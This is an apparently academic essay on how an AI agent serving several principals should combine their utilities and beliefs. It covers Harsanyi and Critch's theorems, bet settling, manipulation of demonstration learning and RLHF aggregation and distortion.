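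The farm partners' manager learned from a dry year by averaging the original beliefs and then updating. Each forecaster's influence on the manager's belief grew or shrank with their success, by the same formula as in priority shifting. An agent can apply that formula to beliefs while keeping the weights on utilities fixed. It then learns from whoever predicts better without giving that person more cake, but it gives up the bets that its principals wanted.

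### Principals who reserve judgment

Spurious unanimity can arise even among principals with the same beliefs, if those beliefs are vague. The standard Pareto principle applies when everyone likes one option at least as much as another. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, study a counterpart they call Pareto\*, under which the agent should not like the first option at least as much as the second if nobody else does. This condition also covers people who cannot decide between the two.

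In one example, two politicians consider a reform whose effects depend on international affairs. The reform gives Ann a utility of 30 in one state and −70 in the other, and the numbers are reversed for Bob. Keeping the present policy gives both of them 0. Both think either state could have any probability from 20% to 80%. If the state that favors Ann has a probability of 80%, her expected utility from the reform is 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10, so she will not say that the present policy is at least as good. Bob will not say so either, because the state that favors him could also have a probability of 80%.

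Pareto\* therefore forbids the agent to say that the present policy is better. But the reform gives Ann and Bob a total of −40 in both states, so an agent that weights them equally must think the present policy better, whatever it believes about international affairs. Kurata and Nakamura prove that Pareto\* generally forces the agent to follow one person's tastes, even when everyone has the same set of priors. The exception is a group whose members all share a single exact prior.

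The problem disappears if the condition applies only to options on which people have the same tastes. Suppose Ann and Bob both get 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so the reform is worthwhile only if the first state is at least 70% likely. Ann allows 60% to 80%, and Bob allows 20% to 30%. Neither will say that the reform is at least as good as the present policy. The rule of Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon for such cases would still let the agent settle on 80% and choose the reform. Under Kurata and Nakamura's condition, the agent must keep some weighted average of each pair of priors, one from Ann and one from Bob. One pair is 60% and 30%, so the agent must consider some probability between 30% and 60% and cannot endorse the reform.

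In *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, Kurata and Nakamura (2026) apply Pareto\* to people who agree on all probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. If everyone ranks at least one pair of outcomes in the same order, the condition no longer makes anyone a dictator. It only requires the agent to keep a weighted sum for every combination of the utility functions that its principals consider possible. In these models, unanimity is misleading because of vague or conflicting beliefs, not indecision as such.

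### The case for settling the bet anyway

Most of these restrictions describe what society or a regulator should approve, but an agent that works for Alice and Bob serves two people who both asked for the bet. Refusing it means declining to act on what each of them believes. If each can expect more than 20 elsewhere, they may have no reason to share an agent.

Critch and Russell recommend Pareto-optimal policies with this problem in mind. They suggest that a team might share an office assistant, a family might share a group of household robots, and several companies or nations might share a security system. Principals will choose a shared system over separate ones only if each finds sharing attractive enough by their own beliefs. For nations, an arms race might be far worse than an unwise bet.

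Refusing to settle a bet may also achieve little if the principals can trade afterwards. Suppose the agent always cuts the cake in half, but Alice and Bob have agreed that Bob will give Alice his half if the cake is red and Alice will give Bob hers if it is green. They have made the same bet without the agent. Gilboa and colleagues show that when people accept a trade that fails the no-betting test, a bookmaker who sees it can design another bet that they would also accept, even if they started with no risk, and can charge a fee for it. The agent's refusal matters most when the principals cannot trade on their own, for example because the agent controls something they cannot transfer later.

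However, the principals have some reason to distrust their enthusiasm for betting. Suppose Alice and Bob have many such disagreements and each turns out to be right half the time. They will average 15 each from betting, compared with 20 from splitting. If they expect this, they could both gain by telling the agent in advance not to settle their bets. But a principal who is 90% sure on each occasion does not expect to be right only half the time, so the rule will appeal only to people who trust their past record more than their present confidence.

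The objection to betting is also stronger when the principals act for others. Gilboa and colleagues find the case for restrictions strongest for institutions that manage other people's money, such as retirement funds. Two governments that share an AI system are similar, because their citizens would bear the losses from a bet that only the leaders wanted. It is harder to see why the agent should overrule two adults who stake their own shares of a cake.

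Critch and Russell suggest that contracts might become more attractive if people made the bets in them explicit. Doing so would also help principals notice bets they do not want. A joint policy for a complicated system could contain hundreds of bets, and the principals may not know that a particular clause appeals to both of them only because they expect different things to happen. The agent could list these clauses and ask whether the principals want them. In the simplest case, it would tell Alice and Bob that its policy gives one of them nothing, and that at least one of them would reject it if they agreed about the colour.

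### Should the principals talk first?

Before they bet, Alice and Bob could ask why they disagree. Aumann's 1976 theorem implies that their probabilities must be equal if they have a common prior and those probabilities are common knowledge.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives the event probability a and Bob gives it probability b. Consider all the situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between them. In each one, Alice's information gives the event probability a, so averaging over all of them with the common prior also gives a. The same reasoning for Bob gives b. Both averages use the same prior over the same situations, so a = b.

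The theorem requires the two probabilities to be common knowledge, which takes more than each person having heard the other's number. In the example with three colours, Alice and Bob both put the chance of green at 50%, but this is not yet common knowledge. When Bob announces his 50%, Alice realizes that he cannot have seen a red cake, since he would then have said 0%. She already knows that the cake is not blue, so it must be green. Bob can reach the same conclusion from Alice's announcement. Dietrich mentions some economists who deal with spurious unanimity in a similar way, by applying the Pareto principle only when the unanimous preference is common knowledge.

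This reasoning should also make Alice cautious about betting. If she knows that Bob may have looked at the cake, his willingness to bet on green is evidence that it is green. With a common prior, every offer to bet gives the other side a reason to refuse. Yet people constantly trade on their disagreements in financial markets, and Gilboa and colleagues take the large volume of this trade as a sign that lasting differences in belief are common and important. These differences may come from different priors, or from different information when people do not know what others could have observed.

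The agent's choice should therefore depend on why its principals disagree. If they have different information, they can both benefit from sharing it, and a bet made beforehand would reward whoever happened to know more. If they have shared everything and still disagree because their priors differ, further discussion will not help, and Critch's control theorem applies.

Even partial deference can remove the wish to bet. Under Critch's method, the principals look for a stable pair of beliefs, in which each principal's belief is their response to the other's. Suppose Alice would move halfway from 90% towards whatever Bob finally believes, and Bob would move halfway from 10% towards whatever Alice finally believes. The only stable pair is about 63% for Alice and 37% for Bob. They still disagree, but the bet is now worth only 19 to each of them, so both prefer half a cake. If each adopted the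 other's belief outright, every shared probability would be stable, and the method would not determine which one to use.

A principal who has information may not benefit from sharing it unless they get more weight in return, as Critch suggested. Suppose Alice and Bob share an agent that can carry out only one project. It will choose Alice's with probability 0.5 and Bob's otherwise. Alice's project is worth 1 to her if the agent uses the right one of two methods, and nothing otherwise. She is 60% sure which is right, so she expects 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Bob knows which method is right. His own project is worth 1 to him and will succeed, so he expects 0.5.

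If Bob tells Alice the answer, she can accept a smaller chance of getting her project and still gain. Any chance between 0.3 and 0.5 would benefit both. At 0.4, for example, Alice expects 0.4 and Bob expects 0.6. Without the trade, Bob has no reason to reveal what he knows, and the agent may waste its effort on the wrong method.

The trade is hard to carry out directly, because Alice cannot check Bob's answer before he tells her, and once he has told her, she no longer needs to give him anything for it. The agent could hold Bob's answer and use it only after the principals have changed the probabilities. This would protect Bob, but it would not protect Alice if his answer were wrong and the agent could not check it.

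## Can the agent learn what its principals want and believe?

Harsanyi's theorem and Critch's control theorem assume that the agent knows its principals' utility functions and priors. A real agent has to learn them from what its principals say and do, and principals who know this may mislead it to get a better result. Even honest principals often reveal only which of two options they prefer. To add up their utilities, the agent also needs to know how strong those preferences are.

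Examples in which a principal gains by lying are easy to construct. In an earlier example, on a scale from 0 to 1, option X was worth 1 to principal 1 and 0 to principal 2, Y was worth 0 and 1, and Z was worth 0.4 and 0.9. An agent that adds the utilities picks Z. Suppose principal 1 claims that Z is worth 0. X and Y then tie at 1, ahead of Z at 0.9. If the agent breaks the tie with a fair coin, principal 1's expected utility rises from 0.4 to 0.5, while principal 2's falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

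### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on. The robot has to work this out from the human's behaviour. Because they share the payoff, the human has an incentive to teach the robot well.

Fickinger and colleagues introduced multi-principal assistance games in July 2020. The robot now acts for several humans and tries to maximize the sum of their payoffs, or some other measure of their welfare, while each human cares only about their own payoff. The game is therefore no longer fully cooperative, and a human may gain by misleading the robot.

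The paper focuses on robots that learn from demonstrations. The robot watches each human perform a task, infers what that person wants, and then acts on behalf of them all. A demonstration therefore works much like a vote, and theorems about voting apply to it.

The most important of these is by the philosopher Allan Gibbard. A method of choosing is straightforward if everyone has a strategy that is best for them whatever the others do. Gibbard proved in 1973 that, when people may have any preferences and chance plays no part, every straightforward method either allows at most two outcomes or is a dictatorship. In 1978 he extended the result to methods that involve chance. Given a technical condition, a straightforward method must be a lottery over methods that each either allow only two outcomes or let one person choose from a fixed set of lotteries.

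For example, an agent could draw one principal at random and do whatever that principal likes best. No principal gains by lying to it. But with options X, Y and Z, it always picks X or Y, which each have a total utility of 1, and never Z, which has a total of 1.3.

### How to mislead a robot that learns from demonstrations

In a second paper, from December 2020, Fickinger and colleagues show that people can feasibly work out how to manipulate a common family of learning methods called feature matching, so difficulty does not protect these methods. They describe behaviour by a list of features, such as how much time the robot spends in each place. They then find a reward function that makes the robot's expected features equal to their average in the demonstrations.

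Suppose two people show a robot how to divide its time between a garden and a kitchen. The first demonstrates spending 30% of the time in the garden, while the second wants the robot to spend 60% there. If the second person demonstrates 60%, the average of the two demonstrations is 45%, but if they demonstrate 90%, the average is the 60% they want.

With N people, the manipulator's best demonstration has features equal to N times the desired features minus the sum of everyone else's. If no possible demonstration has these features, the manipulator looks for the closest one. Finding it is a least-squares problem, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time, so the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

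Fickinger and colleagues had already tried a similar attack on a 5-by-6 grid with three features. The program recommended an honest demonstration when the other person's wishes were close to the manipulator's, but a misleading one when the other person cared only about a feature that didn't matter to the manipulator. A person's best demonstration can therefore depend on who else is teaching the robot.

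### Demonstrations that cost something

People may be more honest if they have to live with the results of their own demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to cook by making dinner, for example, has to eat the dinner. Fickinger and colleagues call a method "collegial" if the humans earn enough of their reward through their own work. They suppose that each person maximizes

β·(reward from the demonstration) + (expected reward from what the robot then does),

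where β measures how much the demonstration matters. If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, they state that every method is straightforward when β is greater than M. The reason is clearest when the robot acts only once. A demonstration that is not the person's favourite loses at least 1 unit of reward, which costs them at least β, while changing the robot's action can gain them at most M. If the robot acts for T steps and the rewards add up, a lie could gain as much as T·M, so this argument needs β to be greater than T·M.

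If rewards need not be whole numbers, the condition becomes β > M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best reward and a lower one. This can be demanding, because someone who likes two actions almost equally loses little reward by demonstrating the wrong one.

A smaller β can still help. Suppose three people vote on three options, the option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. One voter values the options at a, b and c, from best to worst, and the other two vote for this voter's second-best and worst options. If the voter votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, which gives the voter an average utility of 1/3. If the voter votes for the second-best option instead, it wins and gives the voter b. The voter therefore gains by lying if b is more than 1/3, which is true of a third of all possible utility functions.

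Now let β be 1, so that voters also receive the utility of whatever they vote for. An honest vote is worth a + 1/3 and a lie is worth 2b. A voter with utilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would have lied before, but now prefers honesty, since 0.83 is more than 0.8. The share of utility functions for which lying can pay falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

Fickinger and colleagues apply the same idea to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that pranksters taught to post racist messages. They think this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where people face consequences for offensive messages. But the pressure to behave well at work could hide what people really want.

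Another weakness of honest demonstrations is that they show only what each person likes best. Suppose three actions are worth 0.6, 0.4 and 0 to one person, and 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to another. The second action has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. Fickinger and colleagues suggest letting people take turns controlling the robot and rewarding them only for actions they have not chosen before, so that they also reveal their second and third choices. With m actions, the best possible total is then at most a constant multiple of √(m·log m) times the robot's expected total.

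### Reporting a false prior

Principals can also lie about their beliefs. A reviewer of the paper by Desai and colleagues thought priority shifting would discourage this, because rewarding accurate models "eliminates the problem of cheating".

The following calculation uses only the control theorem's rule and the payoffs from the cake example (30 for a whole cake and 20 for half), but it does not come from the published papers. Alice and Bob start with equal weights. Alice really thinks the cake has a 0.9 chance of being red, and Bob thinks the chance is 0.3. As before, the robot cuts the cake in half if Alice's updated share of the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives it all to whoever has more weight.

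| Alice's report | Her share if red | Her share if green | If red | If green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (true) | 0.75 | 0.125 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 21 |
| 0.62 (false) | 0.674 | 0.352 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 14 |

The expected utilities use Alice's and Bob's true beliefs. When Alice tells the truth, she has more weight than she needs to win a red cake, but too little to get even half of a green one. By understating her confidence, she gives up some of the excess weight and keeps enough to get half of a green cake. Any report between 0.60 and 0.65 has the same effect.

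The reviewer's argument does hold if we measure Alice's success by the logarithm of the ratio of her weight to Bob's, which she expects to be highest if she reports her true prior. But she wants cake, and the amount she gets does not rise in proportion to that logarithm.

Alice needs to know Bob's report to find the right lie. She can often work it out, because the control theorem assumes that the principals know each other's priors. Bob can lie too. If he expects Alice to report 0.62, he can report 0.2, which restores the original bet. Alice can then reply with 0.5 and get half of a green cake again. If both report 0.5, and the robot cuts the cake whenever two options tie, neither can gain by changing their report. Each then gets 20, which is less than either expected when both were honest.

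### One reward function for many people

Suppose now that everyone is honest. To turn people's choices between responses into a reward function, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person picks response x over response y with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s·(u(x) − u(y)))).

The number s measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. At s = 0 they choose at random, and when s is large they almost always pick the response with the higher utility.

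Developers fit a single reward function to everybody's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes it as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose wishes best explain all those choices. If people want different things, maximizing this function may not maximize their average utility.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example with two options and s = 1. One option is worth 0 to everyone. The other is worth 1 to 70% of people and −M to the remaining 30%. If M is 9, the second option has an average utility of 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9 = −2. But people in the majority pick it 73% of the time, so it wins about 51% of all comparisons, and RLHF gives it the higher reward. Raising M to 1,000 makes the option far worse on average but hardly changes the comparisons, because the minority already almost never picked it.

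Aouad and colleagues also show that if the differences between responses follow a normal distribution, RLHF recovers the direction of a weighted average of people's utility functions, in which each person's weight is the average variance of their choices. RLHF therefore gives the least weight to people with the strongest preferences, because their choices vary least. The variance is about 0.2 (0.73 × 0.27) for someone who picks an option 73% of the time, and almost zero for someone who picks it 99.99% of the time.

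Aouad and colleagues would rather maximize average utility, and they cite Harsanyi's theorem as the justification. They acknowledge that the theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, while their utilities describe sure outcomes. In their model, a difference of one unit means that someone picks the option with higher utility 73% of the time. Two people with the same wishes can therefore have different utilities if one answers more carefully. The average then gives the more careful person more weight, though no one has argued that it should.

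### How much utility can comparisons lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by distortion. They divide the highest average utility any policy could achieve by the average utility of the policy a method produces, and take the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 2 means people may get only half the average utility they could have had. Utilities lie between 0 and 1. The number of comparisons is unlimited, so the loss does not come from too little data.

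If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2)·(1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

when there are many possible responses. Suppose people pick the worst possible response over the best possible one only 1% of the time. Then s is about 4.6, and D is about 2.34.

To see where the loss comes from, suppose 18.7% of people assign a utility of 1 to response A and 0 to all the others, while the rest assign 0 to A and 0.1 to each of the others. With s at 4.6, the minority picks A 99% of the time, and the majority picks its rival about 61% of the time. A therefore wins half of its comparisons, and the other responses also win half of theirs against each other. A has an average utility of 0.187 and the others have 0.081, but the comparison data don't distinguish A from the rest.

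This happens because a utility difference of 0.1 moves the probability of a choice from 50% to 61%, while a difference of 1 moves it only to 99%. Mild preferences therefore get disproportionately large weight. The formula for D compares the rate at which the probability changes for a very small difference with the rate for the largest possible one.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound. Instead of fitting a reward function, it looks for a policy that no other policy would beat in more than half of all comparisons. RLHF does worse. Developers usually keep a trained model close to the original one, and this makes a large difference to its guarantee:

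| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far the model may change | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF | At most D², and at least about s when s is large | Can grow exponentially with s |

D² is about 5.5 when s is 4.6. The exponential case arises when most comparisons involve a response that the original model rarely produces. RLHF then fits its rewards mainly to those comparisons. But if the model has to stay close to the original, it must choose between two other responses, and their rewards may be in the wrong order. If developers do not draw the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion of RLHF can have no limit.

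These are worst cases, and a real population may lose much less. But the lower bound shows that more comparisons of the same kind cannot remove the problem.

### Following the majority

*The Sign Estimator* proposes a simple change to RLHF. The method looks for a utility function that agrees with as many individual choices as possible, rather than one that matches how often people choose each response. In effect, it follows the majority on each pair of responses.

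The method ranks responses correctly if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, though it doesn't recover how far apart the responses' average utilities are. If two responses have the same average utility, then by symmetry each wins half of the comparisons. Raising the average utility of one makes people more likely to pick it, so the response with the higher average always wins a majority.

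Aouad and colleagues tested this on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. A language model estimated how likely each simulated person was to prefer one response over the other in each of 43,834 pairs. Compared with RLHF, the method reduced the angle between the estimated and true average utility functions from 63° to 41°, and reduced how often the estimate picked the wrong response from about 12% to 8%. The simulated population did not satisfy the symmetry assumption exactly, so the method does not seem to need the assumption to hold exactly.

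However, the method fails in the example that motivates it. The option that 30% of people hate still wins 51% of the comparisons, so a method that follows the majority chooses it too. People's utilities in that example are far from symmetrical, and the strength of preferences matters most when protecting a small group with a great deal at stake.

### Different responses for different people

A language model can treat users differently. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, study a model that knows which groups each user belongs to, for example from their account settings. The groups may overlap, so the developers cannot simply train a separate policy for each one.

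Their algorithm keeps a policy for every group and answers each user with a mixture of the policies for that user's groups. After each comparison, it adjusts the policies and their weights in the mixture. As comparisons accumulate, the distortion bound approaches D for all groups at once, with each group's result measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups need more comparisons.

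If knowing someone's groups reveals nothing about their wishes, no algorithm can guarantee a distortion below D. But if almost everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and expertise. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with the algorithm, 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.12 when the coffee was chosen at random. Nash learning therefore served its worst-off group worse than random choice did, even though it raised average utility over the whole population.

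This approach avoids conflict between principals by giving them different things where it can. It can't help Ruth and Ines, because their agent can't sell the house for one sister and keep it for the other.

### Asking how much

The agent could instead ask people how strong their preferences are. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows that it may need to even for a single principal. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error in one answer, while model B slightly improves the style of two others. B wins two comparisons out of three, but the principal may care far more about the medical error. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the model a person would like most if it sees only which responses that person prefers.

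The Bradley-Terry model estimates how strongly people prefer one response to another from how often they choose it. But people will almost always reject a response with an obvious spelling mistake, just as they will almost always reject one with dangerous medical advice, so the two preferences look equally strong in the data.

Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. Each answer took about 6% to 10% longer than an ordinary comparison. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with a mean squared error about 56% lower than that of a model trained on ordinary comparisons. The payments were hypothetical.

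Money is harder to defend as a measure when there are several principals because, as Fickinger and colleagues point out, willingness to pay is a poor guide to utility when people have unequal wealth. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's answers by the standard deviation of those answers, which removes the effect of someone simply naming larger amounts. This is close to the rule that gives every principal's utilities equal variance, so it too determines how much each person counts.

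The agent could also ask each principal to choose between lotteries, but the choices would show only how strong that principal's preferences are compared with one another, not compared with another principal's.

### The cost of making honesty pay

If an agent takes into account how strong its principals' preferences are, they can influence it by exaggerating. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine a method that estimates a reward function for each person and maximizes their total. They construct a case in which one person disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care about a feature that affects nobody's utility. This pretense reduces the average utility from nearly its maximum to almost zero.

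A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem by Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite to prove that, with k people, any strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. For example, letting one person always decide is strategyproof, but if the other k − 1 people all want something else, the agent satisfies one person when it could have satisfied the other k − 1.

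They get around this result by restricting the problem. Suppose three people's true weights on some feature are 2, 5 and 9. If the agent uses the average, the third person can raise it as far as they like by exaggerating. If the agent uses the median, it stays at 5 as long as the third person reports a number above 5. This works only if the agent can adjust each feature without affecting the others, which is a strong assumption. The agent also has to estimate the weights from noisy comparisons, which leaves a small incentive to lie that shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons each person makes.

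In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) start from a weighted sum of utilities, which they also justify by Harsanyi's theorem. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, and that the agent faces many separate questions, each with two possible answers. One strategyproof method is to put every question to a vote. Each person can only push the result towards one answer or the other, so nobody can exaggerate. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out for a single question because there are only two outcomes. Voting is also strategyproof for many questions because the utilities add up across them and each vote affects only its own question.

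RLHF is a method of this kind. If the questions the model faces are distributed like those in its training data, its average effect on people's welfare is exactly the same as if it answered each question by picking a random person and copying their choice. People stop benefiting from lying as their choices become perfectly consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that methods which estimate each person's reward function separately lack this advantage.

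RLHF is hard to manipulate because it ignores how strongly people feel, but it loses information for the same reason. In the example with a 70% majority, suppose the agent picks a random person and gives everyone that person's favourite option. 70% of the time, it chooses the majority's favourite, which is worth −9 to the minority and −2 on average across everyone. The expected average utility is therefore 0.7 × (−2) = −1.4, when the agent could have guaranteed 0. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss from this kind of random dictatorship can be arbitrarily large unless the weighted sum counts only one person.

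The loss was much smaller in the four sets of real choices, which were about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and responses from language models. People in the kidney and food data mostly agreed on which features were good but differed in how much they cared about them. None of the four sets had the kind of strong minority that causes the worst losses.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also consider an agent that guarantees everyone a minimum level of utility. The best policy with such guarantees still maximizes a weighted sum, but gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below their minimum. In the language model data, which covered 2,387 people, maximizing the ordinary weighted sum, using RLHF and copying a random person each left some people worse off than if the model had answered at random. The guarantees prevented this but lowered average utility. However, the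 agent has to know people's utilities to decide who needs the extra weight, so a principal may now gain by pretending that they would be harmed without it.

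## What is left of sharing the principal's utility when there are several?

An agent shares its principal's utility function when the two functions are equivalent, meaning that one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If several principals share a prior, an agent that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions still has a single utility function, a weighted sum of theirs, but this sum is rarely equivalent to any one principal's function. With two principals and positive weights, it can be equivalent to one principal's function only if the other principal wants the same thing, wants the exact opposite, or is indifferent between all outcomes.

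Suppose Alice and Bob's robot gives each of them a weight of 1 and ignores the cake's colour. It assigns a utility of 30 to giving Alice the whole cake, 40 to giving them half each, and 30 to giving Bob the whole cake. Alice and Bob would each most like to have the whole cake, so the robot's ranking matches neither of theirs. But all three prefer half each to a fair coin toss for the whole cake, which is worth only 15 to Alice, 15 to Bob and 30 to the robot. The rankings that the agent shares with all its principals are the ones on which they all agree. LaCroix points out that these become fewer as the number of principals grows, and that for humanity as a whole there are practically none.

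### How much does each principal lose?

An agent can serve a principal well without sharing her utility function. We can measure how well by comparing it with a hypothetical agent of her own that has her utility function and her prior and chooses from the same options. Her shortfall is the utility she expects from her own agent minus the utility she expects from the shared one. Alice's own agent would give her the whole cake, which is worth 30 to her, while an even split is worth 20, so her shortfall is 10, and Bob's is the same.

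A principal's shortfall is how much less expected utility she gets from the shared agent than she would from an agent of her own. It is never negative, because her own agent would choose whatever gave her the highest expected utility. The shared agent cannot change what each principal's own agent would have achieved, so maximizing a weighted sum of expected utilities is the same as minimizing the sum of shortfalls with the same weights. The minimum is zero when there is one principal, but with several it is zero only if some policy is best for every principal with a positive weight.

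Shortfalls depend on the available options as well as on what the principals want. Two travellers who both like Cardiff best have no shortfall when the agent can send them there, even if their utility functions are not equivalent. If Ruth and Ines toss a coin for the ring, each has a shortfall of 0.5. If ten heirs drew lots for it, each would have an expected utility of 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.9.

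LaCroix holds that alignment comes in degrees and is relative to a principal, so it is incoherent to call a sufficiently complex system aligned without qualification. Shortfalls are one way to measure how aligned a system is with each principal, but each shortfall is in that principal's own units, so comparing them raises the same problems as choosing the weights.

LaCroix also proposes a "scaling hypothesis", which predicts that alignment becomes harder as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an easy case because it has a narrow goal and directly affects few people. The ten heirs fit this hypothesis, but a thousand travellers who all want to go to Cardiff would have no shortfall. The number of principals matters less than whether they want incompatible things from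 a choice the agent must make for all of them.

A shortfall doesn't measure unfairness, since two agents could not each give their owner the whole cake. Whether a principal should join the arrangement depends on what she would get without it, not on her shortfall. If Alice would get 15 without an agreement, the even split gains her 5 despite her shortfall of 10.

### What bet settling does to the shortfalls

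When the principals have different priors, each calculates her shortfall from her own beliefs. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green, which gives these results:

| Policy | Alice's shortfall | Bob's shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Half each | 10 | 10 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 3 | 3 |
| All to Alice if red, half each if green | 1 | 12 |
| All to Alice | 0 | 30 |

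Settling the bet reduces each principal's shortfall, compared with having their own agent, from 10 to 3. But once the robot has seen the cake, one principal has lost nothing and the other has lost all 30.

The bet lowers the total of Alice's and Bob's shortfalls from 20 to 6 if we calculate each shortfall using that person's own beliefs. An outsider who used a single belief about the colour for both would find that the bet raises the total from 20 to 30, whatever that belief was, because whoever loses the bet loses a whole cake. We therefore have to decide whose beliefs to use before we can use the shortfalls to judge whether the robot should carry out the bet.

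### What does the robot believe?

An ordinary agent with prior P and utility function U values a policy by adding up P(s)·U(x) over the possible states, where x is the outcome of the policy in state s. An agent that keeps its principals' outlooks separate instead adds up

w₁·p₁(s)·u₁(x) + w₂·p₂(s)·u₂(x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the principals' priors. As before, this reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum if the priors are the same, and to a single averaged prior if the utility functions are. If both differ, we generally cannot separate the expression into one prior and one utility function.

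With equal starting weights, the robot's term for a red cake is 0.45·u₁ + 0.05·u₂, and its term for a green one is 0.05·u₁ + 0.45·u₂. Changing P(red) makes a whole term larger or smaller, but it cannot reverse the nine-to-one ratio in Alice's favour.

We can still describe the robot as maximizing expected utility if we let the value of an outcome depend on the state. Such state-dependent utilities are common in insurance, since money may be worth more or less to someone after an accident. To find the robot's, we choose any prior that gives both colours a positive probability, then divide each term by the probability of its colour. Here are the results for two different priors:

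| Assumed chance of red | Colour | All to Alice | Half each | All to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Red | 27 | 20 | 3 |
| 50% | Green | 3 | 20 | 27 |
| 80% | Red | 16.9 | 12.5 | 1.9 |
| 80% | Green | 7.5 | 50 | 67.5 |

Apart from rounding, both descriptions give every policy the same expected utility, so we could never learn whether the robot's prior for red is 50% or 80% by watching it divide cakes.

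By the impossibility theorems, an agent with one prior and one utility function generally has to ignore all but one of its principals. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, examines whether state-dependent utilities avoid this result. If utilities can depend on the state without restriction, the impossibility disappears, but the agent's preferences no longer determine its probabilities. Mongin thinks this gives up much of the point of Bayesian theory.

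Other theories allow state-dependent utilities but add enough structure to recover the probabilities. In one by Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind, we also ask what the agent would prefer if it assigned probabilities we specify to the states. The answers show how much each outcome is worth to the agent in each state. We can then work out its actual probabilities by comparing those answers with its actual preferences. For example, if the robot said it would make all the same choices with a 50% chance of red, its own probability of red would be 50%.

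Mongin shows that the impossibility returns in this theory, although the proof needs stronger technical assumptions, which he applies to only some of the states. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane similarly found in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991) that two Bayesians can have a compromise that is both Bayesian and Paretian only under very restrictive conditions, even if utilities are state-dependent and identifiable.

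Mongin also doubts that people can make sense of asking what they would prefer if they had someone else's probabilities. The question is even less clear for the robot, because it uses two probabilities of red and we haven't said which one to replace. The robot seems better described as having two sets of beliefs, one for each principal, than as having a single real set.

### "Is" and "ought"

There is another way to give the robot a single prior and a single utility function, which is to add to the possible states. In Critch's proof, an imaginary coin decides whose outlook is true, so a state includes the result of the coin flip as well as the colour of the cake. With equal weights, the robot's prior is:

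| | Red | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's outlook is true | 45% | 5% |
| Bob's outlook is true | 5% | 45% |

The robot has the utility function of whichever principal's outlook is true, so it acts as if the principal who is right about the world is also right about what to pursue. Seeing a red cake makes it more confident that it should give the cake to Alice.

Critch notes that many people would call it a type error to treat the colour of the cake as evidence about who should eat it, since this confuses what is the case with what ought to happen. Alice and Bob don't reason this way themselves, since they can update their beliefs without changing their utility functions.

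An agent in an assistance game, by contrast, learns what its principal wants from her behaviour. If the robot discovers that Alice is allergic to cake, it should change the utilities it assigns to her. When it sees a red cake, it learns nothing about what Alice or Bob wants, so it changes only the weights on their utility functions, because they accepted that change in advance.

The two readings also differ on what the robot should think of other agreements. If Alice and Bob told it to keep their weights fixed, a robot that took the coin literally would think they were asking it to ignore evidence about what it ought to do. A robot that regarded the weights as terms of an agreement would have no reason to object. So the coin is useful for finding the best policy, but the agreement better explains why the robot should follow it.

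If one principal predicts much better than the other, the robot may end up almost aligned, in the original sense, with that principal alone. In the version with a new cake every day, Alice had 99.7% of the weight after 100 cakes. The robot then gives her the next cake whatever its colour, as her own agent would. On that cake, her shortfall is 0 and Bob's is 30.

### Principals who want the agent to know less

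A single principal has good reason to help an agent that shares her utility function and beliefs, because the more it learns about the world and her, the better it can serve her. With several principals, this may no longer be true.

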